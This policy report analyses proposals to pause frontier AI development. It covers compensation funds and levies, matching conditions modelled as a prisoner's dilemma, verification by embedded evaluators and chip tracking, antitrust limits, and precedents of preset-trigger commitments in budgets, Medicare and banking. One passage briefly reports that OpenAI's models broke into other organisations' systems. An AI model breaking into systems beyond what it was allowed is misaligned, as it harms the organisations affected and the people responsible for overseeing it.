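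Protecting researchers' salaries would cost less than covering the losses on idle hardware. The full draft of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. If each earned $500,000 a year, an invented figure, six months' pay would total $1.25bn, less than a third of the $4bn lost on one idle cluster. Protecting salaries would also make the pause safer, because researchers with a secure income have less reason to move to a country that hasn't paused. The draft cites the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful work.

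Hardly any AI proposal contains a real compensation scheme. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would ban large training runs, and they concede in the conference version that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They discuss compensation briefly in an appendix to the full draft. Governments could buy chips outright, or let owners keep them in monitored buildings and offer incentives such as subsidised electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction.

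Those payments are meant to persuade people to hand over chips that inspectors would struggle to find. The drafters rate them as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 high-end chips, but don't list them as useful within a country for clusters of 10,000 or more. A laboratory with $500,000 worth of chips might therefore be offered payment, while the companies with the most to lose would keep their data centres and run older models in them. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, has since argued that large investments based on continued progress will make restraint politically harder, but does not recommend compensating the investors.

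Other proposals would help people who lose work because of AI. Fortune (2026) reports on a US bill that would tax AI tokens to fund jobs, and on a proposed tax credit of up to $2,500 a year per employee for companies that retrain their workers. A pause would put different people out of work, including builders on data-centre sites.

### Germany's payments for closing coal plants

In 2020 Germany passed a law to stop generating electricity from coal by 2038. It then agreed to pay its two main producers of power from lignite, a soft brown coal, for closing early. According to EU Reporter's *Commission approves €2.6 billion state aid to RWE for early closure* (2023), Germany notified the European Commission in 2021 of a plan to pay €4.35bn, with €2.6bn for RWE and up to €1.75bn for LEAG. In return, both companies gave up the right to sue over the closures, including under investment treaties.

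Germany's coal-exit deal with LEAG treated idle capital, staff costs and lost profit separately. The German economy ministry allocated about €1.2bn for social costs and repurposing LEAG's mines, and €550m for forgone earnings, according to VCPost's *EU Pays Germany $ 1.9 Billion for LEAG's Coal Exit* (2024). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* adds that an approved formula would determine the forgone profits. A formula also suits AI, because nobody can say in advance what a halted model would have earned.

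The companies have largely complied so far. RWE was due to receive its money in instalments up to 2030, and it had already closed five generating units when the Commission approved the aid in December 2023, according to RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase-out of coal*. But the law required the closures, so they can't be attributed to the payment alone. LEAG has a shorter record because its plants are due to close in 2028, 2029, 2035 and 2038, according to Clean Energy Wire.

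It is harder to tell whether Germany paid too much. The Commission found that LEAG's aid was limited to the minimum necessary. Critics had argued that rising carbon prices would have closed many of the plants anyway, in which case Germany was paying for profits the plants would never have made. RWE later agreed to leave coal in 2030, eight years early, and said it would receive no additional compensation for this (RWE 2023). The original sum may therefore have been generous, though RWE also got permission to run two units for longer in the short term.

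The payments were also slow. Germany had to amend the 2021 agreement to meet the Commission's objections, and the Commission cleared LEAG's part only in November 2025 (Energie-Chronik, *Agreement on ending lignite-fired power generation can finally come into force*, 2025). LEAG signed the final contract that December, with its first instalment due at the end of the year (Linklaters, 2025). LEAG could wait because its first closures were years away, but an AI company whose computers stopped tomorrow could not. Any EU government that wanted to pay such a company would probably also need the Commission's approval, so that approval is worth getting before a pause.

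### Trawlers that paid for their own buyback

In 2003 the US government paid about $46m to buy out 91 trawlers, about a third of the fleet that caught groundfish, such as sole and cod, off the Pacific coast. Congress provided $10m. The rest was a government loan, which the owners of the remaining boats were to repay over 30 years through a fee of up to 5% on their catch. The reasoning was that they would have more fish to themselves.

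The payment secured compliance because the government cancelled the permits and the boats' right to fish, so an owner couldn't take the money and carry on. An auction helped limit overpayment. Owners named their price, and the government accepted the bids lowest relative to each boat's past earnings. The owners of the remaining boats fared less well. Interest on the loan built up before the government began collecting the fee in 2005, and in 2014 Congress voted to let them refinance.

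An auction would work less well for AI. The fishery needed only some boats to leave, so the government could reject the highest bids. A pause usually requires every leading developer to stop, and there are so few of them that each could hold out for a high price.

### A levy on AI revenue

AI companies could pay into a fund before any pause. If they earned $200bn a year between them, a 1% levy would raise $2bn a year and take two years to cover the $4bn lost on the idle $40bn cluster. Covering the losses on ten such clusters would take 20 years, or two years with a 10% levy. If the pause were triggered after only one year, the government could lend the fund the difference and recover it from later revenue, as it did with the trawlers.

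Compensation makes it easier for a developer to keep a promise to pause. If a pause costs a company $6bn and a compensation fund pays $4bn of that, a penalty of just over $2bn for refusing makes pausing the cheaper choice, even if the company gives no weight to the harm a pause would prevent. Without the fund, the penalty would have to exceed $6bn.

Compensation can have the opposite effect on a government that has to find the money itself. In the earlier example with two alarms, halting averted an expected loss of $81bn at a cost of $60bn, so it was worth doing. Compensation of $30bn would not change that, since it only moves part of the cost from companies to taxpayers. But a finance minister facing a $30bn bill might well argue for waiting. That argument would be much weaker if the industry had already paid the money into a fund, which is probably the best reason to collect it early.

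### Objections to paying

Many people would resent paying the companies that created the danger. *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms*, by the research group AI Now Institute, urges the government to make clear that it will not tolerate a bailout for the industry. A pause fund could easily become one, because some AI investments may fail even without a pause. *After the AI Crash* (2026) compares the estimated $2 trillion in annual revenue that the industry needs with the $13bn that OpenAI earned in 2025 and the $4bn that Anthropic earned. Sales have grown quickly since, but a developer heading for bankruptcy would still welcome a pause if the compensation paid its bills.

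A levy partly answers this objection, because the industry would pay for its own losses. The fund could also exclude falls in share prices and cap what any one company receives. Excluding a company whose own carelessness set off the trigger would treat it like a carmaker, which gets nothing for recalling faulty brakes, but it would also give the company another reason to hide the incident. A reasonable compromise would be to halve the company's payment and restore some of it if the company reports promptly.

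Payment can also encourage people to build things in order to be bought out. The economists Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila showed in 2005 that if fishermen expect a buyback, they have a reason to acquire more boats first, which can leave the fishery worse off. Compensation for a pause could likewise encourage companies to build more clusters, as a levee encourages people to build on a flood plain. Paying less than the full loss would weaken this incentive. A company that recovered 60% of the $4bn would still lose $1.6bn on its idle chips, so it would have little reason to build a cluster just to collect the payment.

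A cut-off date would be stricter. The fund might cover only chips that companies had ordered before legislators introduced the bill, so that nobody could profit by building more afterwards. But if chips have a five-year life, companies would write off all the covered ones within about five years. After that, chip owners would have no cover for a pause and would have strong reasons to fight one. Cover that fell gradually for newer chips, say from 60% to 20%, would keep some protection in place without making new clusters much more attractive.

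The most difficult objection is that any affordable fund would be tiny compared with the companies' value. When Anthropic announced its six-week delay, its market value rose by about $190bn in a day, equal to about 95 years of revenue from the 1% levy. Advocates of compensation can reply that share prices include expected future profits, which US courts are reluctant to compensate. They can also argue that the money should go first to lenders, suppliers and workers, who might otherwise join the developers in opposing a pause.

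No levy could compensate the chip makers and cloud companies, which together lose $12 trillion in Bayesian Investor's model. Regulation after the pause may matter more to them than any payment. In the same model, US shares fall by 24.5% if investors expect light regulation afterwards and by 30.3% if they expect heavy regulation, a difference of about $4 trillion. A government could narrow that range for free by publishing the rules for restarting along with the trigger.

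## Can a company or country commit to pause only if its rivals do?

Compensation can cover what a company loses while its computers stand idle, but not the lead it loses if its rivals keep working. A matching condition, under which a party pauses only if named rivals do too, is meant to protect that lead. It can work if each side finds out fairly quickly whether the other has stopped. Leading AI companies agreed in 2026 to let outsiders watch some of their work, but nothing yet obliges any of them, or any government, to pause when another does.

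### A game with two players

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

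Now suppose both promise to pause as long as the other does. A could still cheat by training in secret. If B detects this, B resumes work too, and A gets only 1. If p is the chance that B detects the cheating, cheating is worth on average

4(1 − p) + 1p = 4 − 3p

to A, and pausing honestly is worth 3. Pausing is the better choice when 3 > 4 − 3p, which means that p must exceed one third.

That threshold is encouragingly low, but it assumes, generously, that B detects cheating before A gains anything from it, can catch up at once and never accuses A wrongly, and that A cares only about the average result. Late detection weakens deterrence the most. If A keeps its advantage for half of the pause before B notices, getting caught is worth 2.5, the average of 4 and 1. Cheating is then worth 4 − 1.5p, so the chance of detection has to exceed two thirds to deter it. If B notices only after two thirds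 of the pause, A is no worse off for cheating even when detection is certain.

False alarms matter less. If B wrongly concludes 10% of the time that an honest A is cheating, and both then race, honest pausing is worth 2.8 to A. The chance of detecting real cheating must then exceed 40% for A to prefer pausing honestly.

Inspections cannot help if the payoffs are different. A government that expected to win a race, and valued the race at more than 3, would refuse to pause however good the inspectors were. Even two willing parties can keep racing forever without breaking their word if each has promised to pause once the other does, so the agreement also needs a start date or a shared trigger.

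A matching condition is more likely to fail as more parties join. If six companies each have an independent 90% chance of complying, all six comply only 53% of the time. An agreement that allows for one defector would hold 89% of the time, but any defector could keep developing AI while the other five paused.

### Five proposals, from a few companies to most of the world

In 2023 the governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed "coordinated pausing". Three more proposals followed in 2026: a pledge for researchers to walk out together, a statement by employees of AI companies, and Amodei's plan for pacing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the widest scope.

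| Proposal | What sets it off | Parties | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing (2023) | A model fails a test for dangerous capabilities | Frontier developers | Notices between developers, or a shared auditor |
| Walk-out pledge (May 2026) | Enough employees sign at every listed company | Researchers at seven US and Chinese companies | Proof of employment, but no check that signatories stop work |
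| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Nothing yet | The US government and its partners | The tools it asks for do not exist yet |
| Amodei's three steps (September 2026) | Nothing in particular, since the limit on speed would be permanent | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then governments including China's | Embedded evaluators inside companies, with no settled method across borders |
| Draft treaty (2025) | The treaty takes effect | The United States, China and as many other countries as possible | Chip tracking and inspections |

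Alaga and Schuett came closest to proposing a complete conditional pause commitment. Under their scheme, a developer whose model failed a test would pause certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would study the dangerous capability, put safeguards in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could be enforced through public pressure, a contract between developers, an auditor they all used, or a law. A developer would lose less by reporting a bad test result than if it had to pause alone, because its rivals would also stop. But a company that had fallen behind might welcome a halt, so someone else would have to confirm the result.

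The forum post *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a walk-out pledge. Each signatory would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier company signed. Until then, organisers would keep the names secret and publish only a running tally for each company, with the company unnamed. Nobody would have to stop work before the others, and signatories could see when the walk-out was getting close.

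The post lists several barriers. Signatories could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. There may be no entirely safe way to verify where someone works without their employer finding out. Requiring N signatures at every company gives the least willing staff a veto, but leaving a company out is risky too. One commenter estimated that the companies they distrusted were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's researchers to take part. The author agreed that the window when researchers could have a major impact may be closing. No organisation has taken up the idea, and the author was not in a position to lead it.

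The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. None of them promised to slow down by signing it. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. That helps when two developers are each willing to pause but would race if they expected the other to race. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

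The first step of Amodei's plan does not depend on rivals doing the same. Each frontier company would give embedded evaluators permanent, employee-like access, and Anthropic has committed to this unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as they will cooperate and others can verify it. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training", so the plan is not a pause commitment, although a pause would need the same access, agreements and verification.

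Amodei ranks possible global agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

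The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop much more. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored building. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would take about 17 days to reach the lower threshold and nearly five years to reach the upper one, at the rough rate of 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip per hour used earlier. Anyone cheating would therefore need many hidden clusters or much better algorithms, and the treaty restricts research on algorithms partly for that reason.

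The treaty's halt would begin when the treaty took effect, would not require new evidence of danger, and could last for decades. It is conditional only in that the United States and China would enter it together. Its drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

### What followed the leaders' agreement

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of four rival AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on Saturday 12 September 2026. Amodei published his plan at 10am. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, agreed an hour later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed at 12:30pm, and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis that evening. Late that night, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they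 didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies.

The most concrete result concerns embedded evaluators, who are to have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea too, and according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators by the end of November. Their job includes checking whether a company keeps its commitments. A promise to pause only if rivals do would need that check, but the evaluators can't order a halt.

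On 29 September President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
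3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These measures could help someone notice a reason to pause, but the accord doesn't define what would trigger a pause or commit the companies to stop. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It created no new regulatory requirements, though according to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

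That month the White House also announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, in connection with a state visit. A hotline could carry the notices that Alaga and Schuett wanted developers to send each other. But it would not oblige either government to halt anything after receiving a notice, and neither could use it to check whether the other was telling the truth.

In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits that would change over time, and Pachocki proposed shared limits on pretraining loss. Changeable limits suit a technology that advances every few months, but the companies could also loosen them.

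None of these steps legally binds anyone to pause. Shareholders or the Federal Trade Commission might bring a case against a company that lied about its safeguards, since both can act against some misleading statements. But such a case needs a specific promise, and no company promised in September to stop if another one did.

### When rivals may not agree to stop

US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and "we will hold back our next model if you hold back yours" sounds a lot like such an agreement. Being motivated by safety may not be a defence. In 1978 an engineering society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept the claim that competition was dangerous as a defence. Agreements on shared safety tests are easier to defend, because they leave each company free to decide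 what to build and when.

A company that publicly offers to pause if its rivals do could face antitrust charges even if no rival accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, which published advertising inserts for newspapers, with inviting its main rival to collude. Valassis had described its pricing plans on a call with stock analysts, apparently so that the rival would hear. A public offer to pause also signals a company's plans to competitors, though regulators may well treat safety more leniently than prices.

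Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about measures a company can take alone, such as admitting evaluators, but not about a halt agreed with rivals. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Signing separate contracts with a shared auditor might not avoid the antitrust problem, because courts sometimes treat such contracts as a single agreement between competitors.

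Companies have safer ways to get the same result. They can lobby together for a law that makes all of them stop, because antitrust law largely protects joint petitions to the government. They could also use voluntary agreements under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. But Congress would have to pass the law and the president would have to approve the agreements, so companies can't use either route to match each other's pauses on their own.

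### Finding out whether a rival has stopped

An evaluator with access to a company's offices and systems would be very unlikely to miss a frontier training run. Smaller or disguised runs are harder to detect. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does when it serves customers, so a company could describe some training as ordinary use. To tell the two apart, evaluators would need to see what the computers did with the answers afterwards.

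Rivals would also need to know what the evaluators found, but Anthropic has redacted much of METR's evidence to keep it from competitors. For a matching condition, though, the evaluators would only have to publish whether the specified work had stopped. Companies could agree to that in advance without revealing how they train their models.

Competitors might not believe the evaluators' findings. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that critics point to many financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and more generally to safety organisations that employ former staff of the companies or accept free use of their models. Amodei's precedent is the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors answer to a government. Letting each company's rivals help choose its evaluators would make the findings more credible.

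Verifying a pause between countries takes more than issuing access badges. The draft treaty would combine records of chip sales, monitoring of electricity use, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would need ongoing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could report what a chip was doing.

Several weak detection methods can be enough together. If three independent methods each had a 20% chance of catching a secret project in time, the chance that at least one would succeed is 49% (1 − 0.8³), above the one third required in the simple game. If the cheat kept its advantage for half of the pause, the required chance would rise to two thirds, and it would take five such methods to just exceed it, at 67%. But the methods would have to be independent, and a government that hid its chips well enough to fool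 one inspector might fool several.

### Who trusts the companies, and who trusts Washington

Suspicion of the companies broke up the September consensus within days. Olson found it odd that Anthropic was warning that its product might destroy humanity while preparing a record share offering. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown negotiated by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Basu notes that on the day the companies signed the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models broke into other organisations' systems.

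The worry that a pause would preserve the leaders' advantage is reasonable if everyone has to stop. A halt that applied only to the most capable models would instead let smaller companies catch up. This would answer Sacks and Gurley's objection, but it would also make the leaders less willing to agree.

Some American companies have a different reason to object. Many use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheaper and easier to adapt. If China stayed out of a pause, Washington might restrict those models to keep the pause from failing, and Olson writes that many US businesses might then revolt.

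Trump's position has shifted several times. On 14 September the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 29 September he presided over the accord. In early November he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and could pass an AI bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may not welcome one.

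If each country will pause only if the other does, this unpredictability may do more harm than steady opposition. China would have to judge whether the United States would still be pausing in six months, and a president can quickly abandon an informal accord. A statute or ratified treaty would be harder to abandon, but for the same reason it would take much longer to secure.

### A freeze that includes China

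In June 2026, Anthropic said a real pause would require companies in several countries, most notably the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). On 6 December, a week after calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, Amodei said he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, Betz reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026).

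Amodei calls the chances of China joining a pause "very low" but says "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He thinks a global pause could provide at least the extra year or two he wants for safety research. He also doubts that an agreed halt would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026), and prefers a mix of national regulation, chip export controls and limits on distillation. He thinks it more realistic that such controls would slow China from outside while the Communist Party, seeing AI as a threat to its rule, slowed it from within.

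That combination is attractive mainly because it needs no promise from China, but it is hard to reconcile with an invitation to pause together. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the hostile reply from China's commerce ministry.

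Export controls make racing less rewarding for China, which could make a pause more attractive to Beijing. But they also widen the American lead, which gives Washington less to gain from stopping and Beijing more reason to suspect that a pause would lock it into second place. The treaty proposal suggests offering participants security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Amodei has proposed nothing similar for China, and wants to keep export controls in place while negotiating.

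### An excuse never to pause?

Critics of matching conditions say that those who promise to stop only if everyone else does will, in practice, carry on. If, for illustration, China had a 5% chance of joining, an American pledge that depended on China would lead to a pause in only one of every 20 cases in which a model proved dangerous. A company that would rather race also has little reason to help design inspections, since they would remove its excuse for not pausing.

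Companies reply that if one of them pauses alone, less careful rivals will take the lead. Anthropic gave this reason when it withdrew its pledge in February, and the pauser's payoff of 0 in the two-player game represents the same fear. But every leading company can say its rivals are less careful, and they can't all be right. Amodei writes that less severe incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

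Companies also use the reply to justify more than it supports. A pause gives up the lead only if it lasts longer than the lead. Amodei makes this point about countries when he writes that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" US companies have over China. The draft treaty estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. On that estimate, all US companies could pause for several weeks without China and still be ahead. A single company could not pause for as long without losing its lead, since its American rivals are often only a few months behind and sometimes level.

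A short first move can be worthwhile even if the rival probably won't follow. Divide the pause in the two-player game into ten equal periods, and suppose that A stops for the first one while B keeps racing. A gets nothing for that period. If B then joins, A gets 3 for the remaining nine tenths, or 2.7 in all. If B doesn't join, A resumes and gets 0.9. Never stopping would have given A 1. If r is the chance that B joins, A should try when

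2.7r + 0.9(1 − r) > 1

which requires r to be above about 6%. If A had instead promised to stop for the whole pause whatever B did, it would need a chance above 37%, and B would have no reason to join, because it could earn 4 by racing on. A's threat to resume gives B its reason to stop.

The requirement that rivals pause too could determine how long a pause lasts rather than whether it starts. When a model crossed an agreed threshold, its developer would halt training for, say, six weeks. It would extend the halt only if evaluators confirmed by then that the named rivals had also stopped. A company could no longer use its rivals' inaction as a reason to do nothing, and it would risk losing only weeks of its lead.

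The calculation assumes that falling behind for a tenth of the time does only a tenth of the harm. Recursive self-improvement could make that false, if a few weeks' head start gave one company a permanent lead. The first move would then have to come early, while AI still sped up research only modestly and the leaders had the least evidence that they needed to stop.

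## Have commitments with preset triggers survived economic pressure in other fields?

Nobody has yet had to carry out a long AI pause because a model met a trigger set years before. Governments have had to decide whether to carry out similar commitments on budgets, doctors' pay, failing banks and river water. In three of these cases, politicians suspended or rewrote the rule once it began to hurt. In two others, officials mostly carried it out, but it achieved less than its designers had hoped. A halt in funding for risky virus research had no preset trigger, but it is a rare example of a pause that ended when a stated condition was met.

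| Commitment | Trigger | Who decided | What compliance cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit targets (1985) | Forecast deficit above the year's target | The president's budget director, from 1987 | Spending cuts of $12bn to $20bn at a time | Congress let one cut stand, cancelled or shrank two, and replaced the targets in 1990 |
| EU Stability and Growth Pact (1997) | Deficit above 3% of GDP | The member states' finance ministers | Tax rises or spending cuts in a weak economy | Ministers suspended the procedures against France and Germany in 2003 |
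| Medicare's Sustainable Growth Rate (1997) | Spending on doctors above a target | A formula, unless Congress overrode it | A pay cut of 4.8% in 2002, and of more than 20% if applied later | One cut, 17 overrides, then repeal in 2015 |
| Prompt corrective action for US banks (1991) | A bank's capital below set ratios | Federal bank regulators | Limits on weak banks and closure of the weakest | Regulators mostly applied it, but failed banks still caused large losses |
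| Colorado River shortage tiers (2007) | Forecast level of Lake Mead below set heights | The US Interior Department | Up to 21% of Arizona's river water | Cuts from 2022, then no agreement on new rules |
| US funding pause on virus research (2014) | None, but laboratory accidents prompted it | The US government | A halt to 21 projects | Funding resumed in 2017 under new review rules |

### Deficit targets that Congress kept changing

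The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a maximum US budget deficit for each year, falling from $171.9bn in 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high around the start of the financial year, the government had to make automatic cuts, half from defence and half from domestic programmes. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, the act's drafters expected later Congresses to be unable or unwilling to meet the targets.

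The act first left the final decision to the comptroller general, who headed Congress's audit office. In July 1986 the Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional because Congress could remove the comptroller general from office. In 1987 Congress passed a law that gave the decision to the president's budget director. By then the forecast deficit for 1988 was far over target, and the law also put off the deadline for balancing the budget by two years. Figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* imply that the 1988 target rose from $108bn to $144bn.

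The automatic cuts took effect three times. In 1986 they saved $11.7bn, the most the act allowed that year, although the forecast deficit was $48.6bn over target. A $20bn cut began in October 1987, but Congress cancelled it in December as part of a budget deal. That deal saved about $34bn in its first year, more than the cut it replaced, so the threat of automatic cuts may have helped even when Congress did not carry them out. In December 1989 Congress reduced a $16.1bn cut for the 1990 financial year to about $4.6bn.

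The trigger depended on the forecast deficit, and the act had no remedy if the actual deficit turned out higher. For 1989 the forecast was $0.5bn below the level that would have set off cuts, but the actual deficit was about $17bn over target. In 1990 the deficit was more than $120bn over target, partly because the government was paying for failed savings banks. The Congressional Research Service judges the targets "ineffective on the whole".

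At the time, the Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester* defended the policy, arguing that the deficit, adjusted for inflation, had more than halved in five years. The deficit fell from $221bn in 1986 to $155bn in 1988 but was back at $220bn by 1990.

That year Congress replaced the targets with caps on annual spending and a rule that new benefits or tax cuts must pay for themselves. These rules covered only what Congress did, so a recession could no longer break them by itself. The Congressional Research Service notes in a separate report on budget controls that the new rules protected savings Congress had already agreed to, whereas the old ones had tried to force it to agree to more. The new rules lasted for most of a decade. In 2000, with the budget in surplus, Congress passed laws to avoid cuts of $6.8bn and $10.5bn.

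### Finance ministers who might be next

Under the Stability and Growth Pact, EU countries promised to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. The European Commission monitors the deficits and recommends action, but the member states' finance ministers decide whether to take it. The ministers gave Germany until 21 May 2003 to act on its excessive deficit. In November the Commission found that Germany had not done enough and asked the ministers to require it to end the excessive deficit by 2005, according to European Sources Online. Further steps could have led to a fine.

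The ministers' vote on 25 November fell short of the required majority. The same day they put the procedures against Germany and France "in abeyance", as the European Court of Justice later recounted. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, immediately warned of "serious dangers" to the pact's credibility.

The Commission sued and partly won. In July 2004 the court annulled the suspension but confirmed that responsibility for budgetary discipline lay essentially with the ministers. DW's *Germany Welcomes Court Ruling* (2004) quotes the German finance ministry's interpretation: "There is no automatism in the deficit procedures." Governments loosened the pact the next year.

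*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* traces the pact's basic weakness to the fact that the governments enforcing it may face the same procedure themselves, so a minister who votes to punish Germany may need Germany's vote later.

### Medicare cuts that grew whenever Congress postponed them

In 1997 Congress set a yearly target for what Medicare, the US health programme for older people, spent on doctors. If spending exceeded the target, a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate lowered later payments until the excess was recovered. The formula cut these payments by 4.8% in 2002. From 2003 to 2014 Congress passed 17 laws to stop further cuts, some for only a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015).

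The formula could originally cut payments by no more than 7% a year. As Congress kept overriding it, the excess spending grew until recovering it at that rate would have taken more than ten years. From 2006, each override therefore made the next cut as large as if Congress had never intervened. This made overrides look cheap in official forecasts, because forecasters had to assume that the postponed cut would go ahead. But if a formula requires a 5% cut every year and Congress postpones five of them, the combined cut is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Medicare's actuaries estimated the cut due in January 2012 at 27.4%.

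Three overrides expired in 2010 before Congress had passed the next one. The first two gaps did little harm because Medicare has to wait two weeks before paying an electronic claim. After the third gap, Congress restored the higher rates retroactively.

The formula still seems to have had some influence. Most overrides froze doctors' pay, and the rest raised it slightly. The increases compounded to about 9% over the 12 years to 2014, while consumer prices rose by more than a quarter. The scheduled cuts probably made a freeze look like a concession to doctors.

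Congress repealed the formula in April 2015, just as a 21% cut was due, according to *SGR Repealed In Historic Bipartisan Agreement* (2015). ENTtoday reported that the repeal law was expected to cost $214bn over ten years, with savings or new revenue covering $73bn. Congress continued to override scheduled cuts after the repeal, and the American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup* describes doctors facing another cut after five years of relying on last-minute overrides.

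### A bank rule that regulators applied too late

Before 1991, US regulators could choose how to treat a bank running short of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, reviewed 72 such cases. In about half, the regulators, who preferred to work with banks informally, had not restored the bank's capital or had not fixed the cause of the shortage. The bank failures of the 1980s cost the deposit insurance funds an estimated $125bn or more, according to GAO's *Bank and Thrift Regulation* (1996).

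Congress replaced much of that discretion with prompt corrective action. Regulators sort banks into five categories by capital and must take harsher steps as a bank drops to lower ones. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If its capital falls to 2% of its assets, regulators normally have to take it over within 90 days.

The rule was little tested for its first 15 years, because the economy was growing and few banks failed. After 2007 more than 300 failed, costing the insurance fund almost $60bn. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that failed after going through the process for low capital caused a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as at failed banks that had not gone through the process. Capital was a late signal, since bad loans and poor management usually show up before capital falls. Over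 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for more than a year.

This comparison covers only failed banks, so it leaves out those the rule may have helped, such as banks that recovered after an early warning or raised capital to stay out of the lower categories. The economists Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks had increased their capital after the law without taking on more credit risk to compensate. Regulators also told GAO that the rule encouraged banks to hold more capital and made closures more orderly. The strong economy may explain part of the increase in capital, so it is hard to say how much the rule reduced losses overall.

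Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the central bank's inspector general, found that regulators had implemented the rule appropriately and that its reliance on capital had limited its effect. But from 2008 regulators used emergency powers to help some of the largest banks, fearing that their failure would impose large losses on creditors and damage confidence in the whole system. An AI model that hospitals and banks rely on would resemble those large banks more than a small-town lender.

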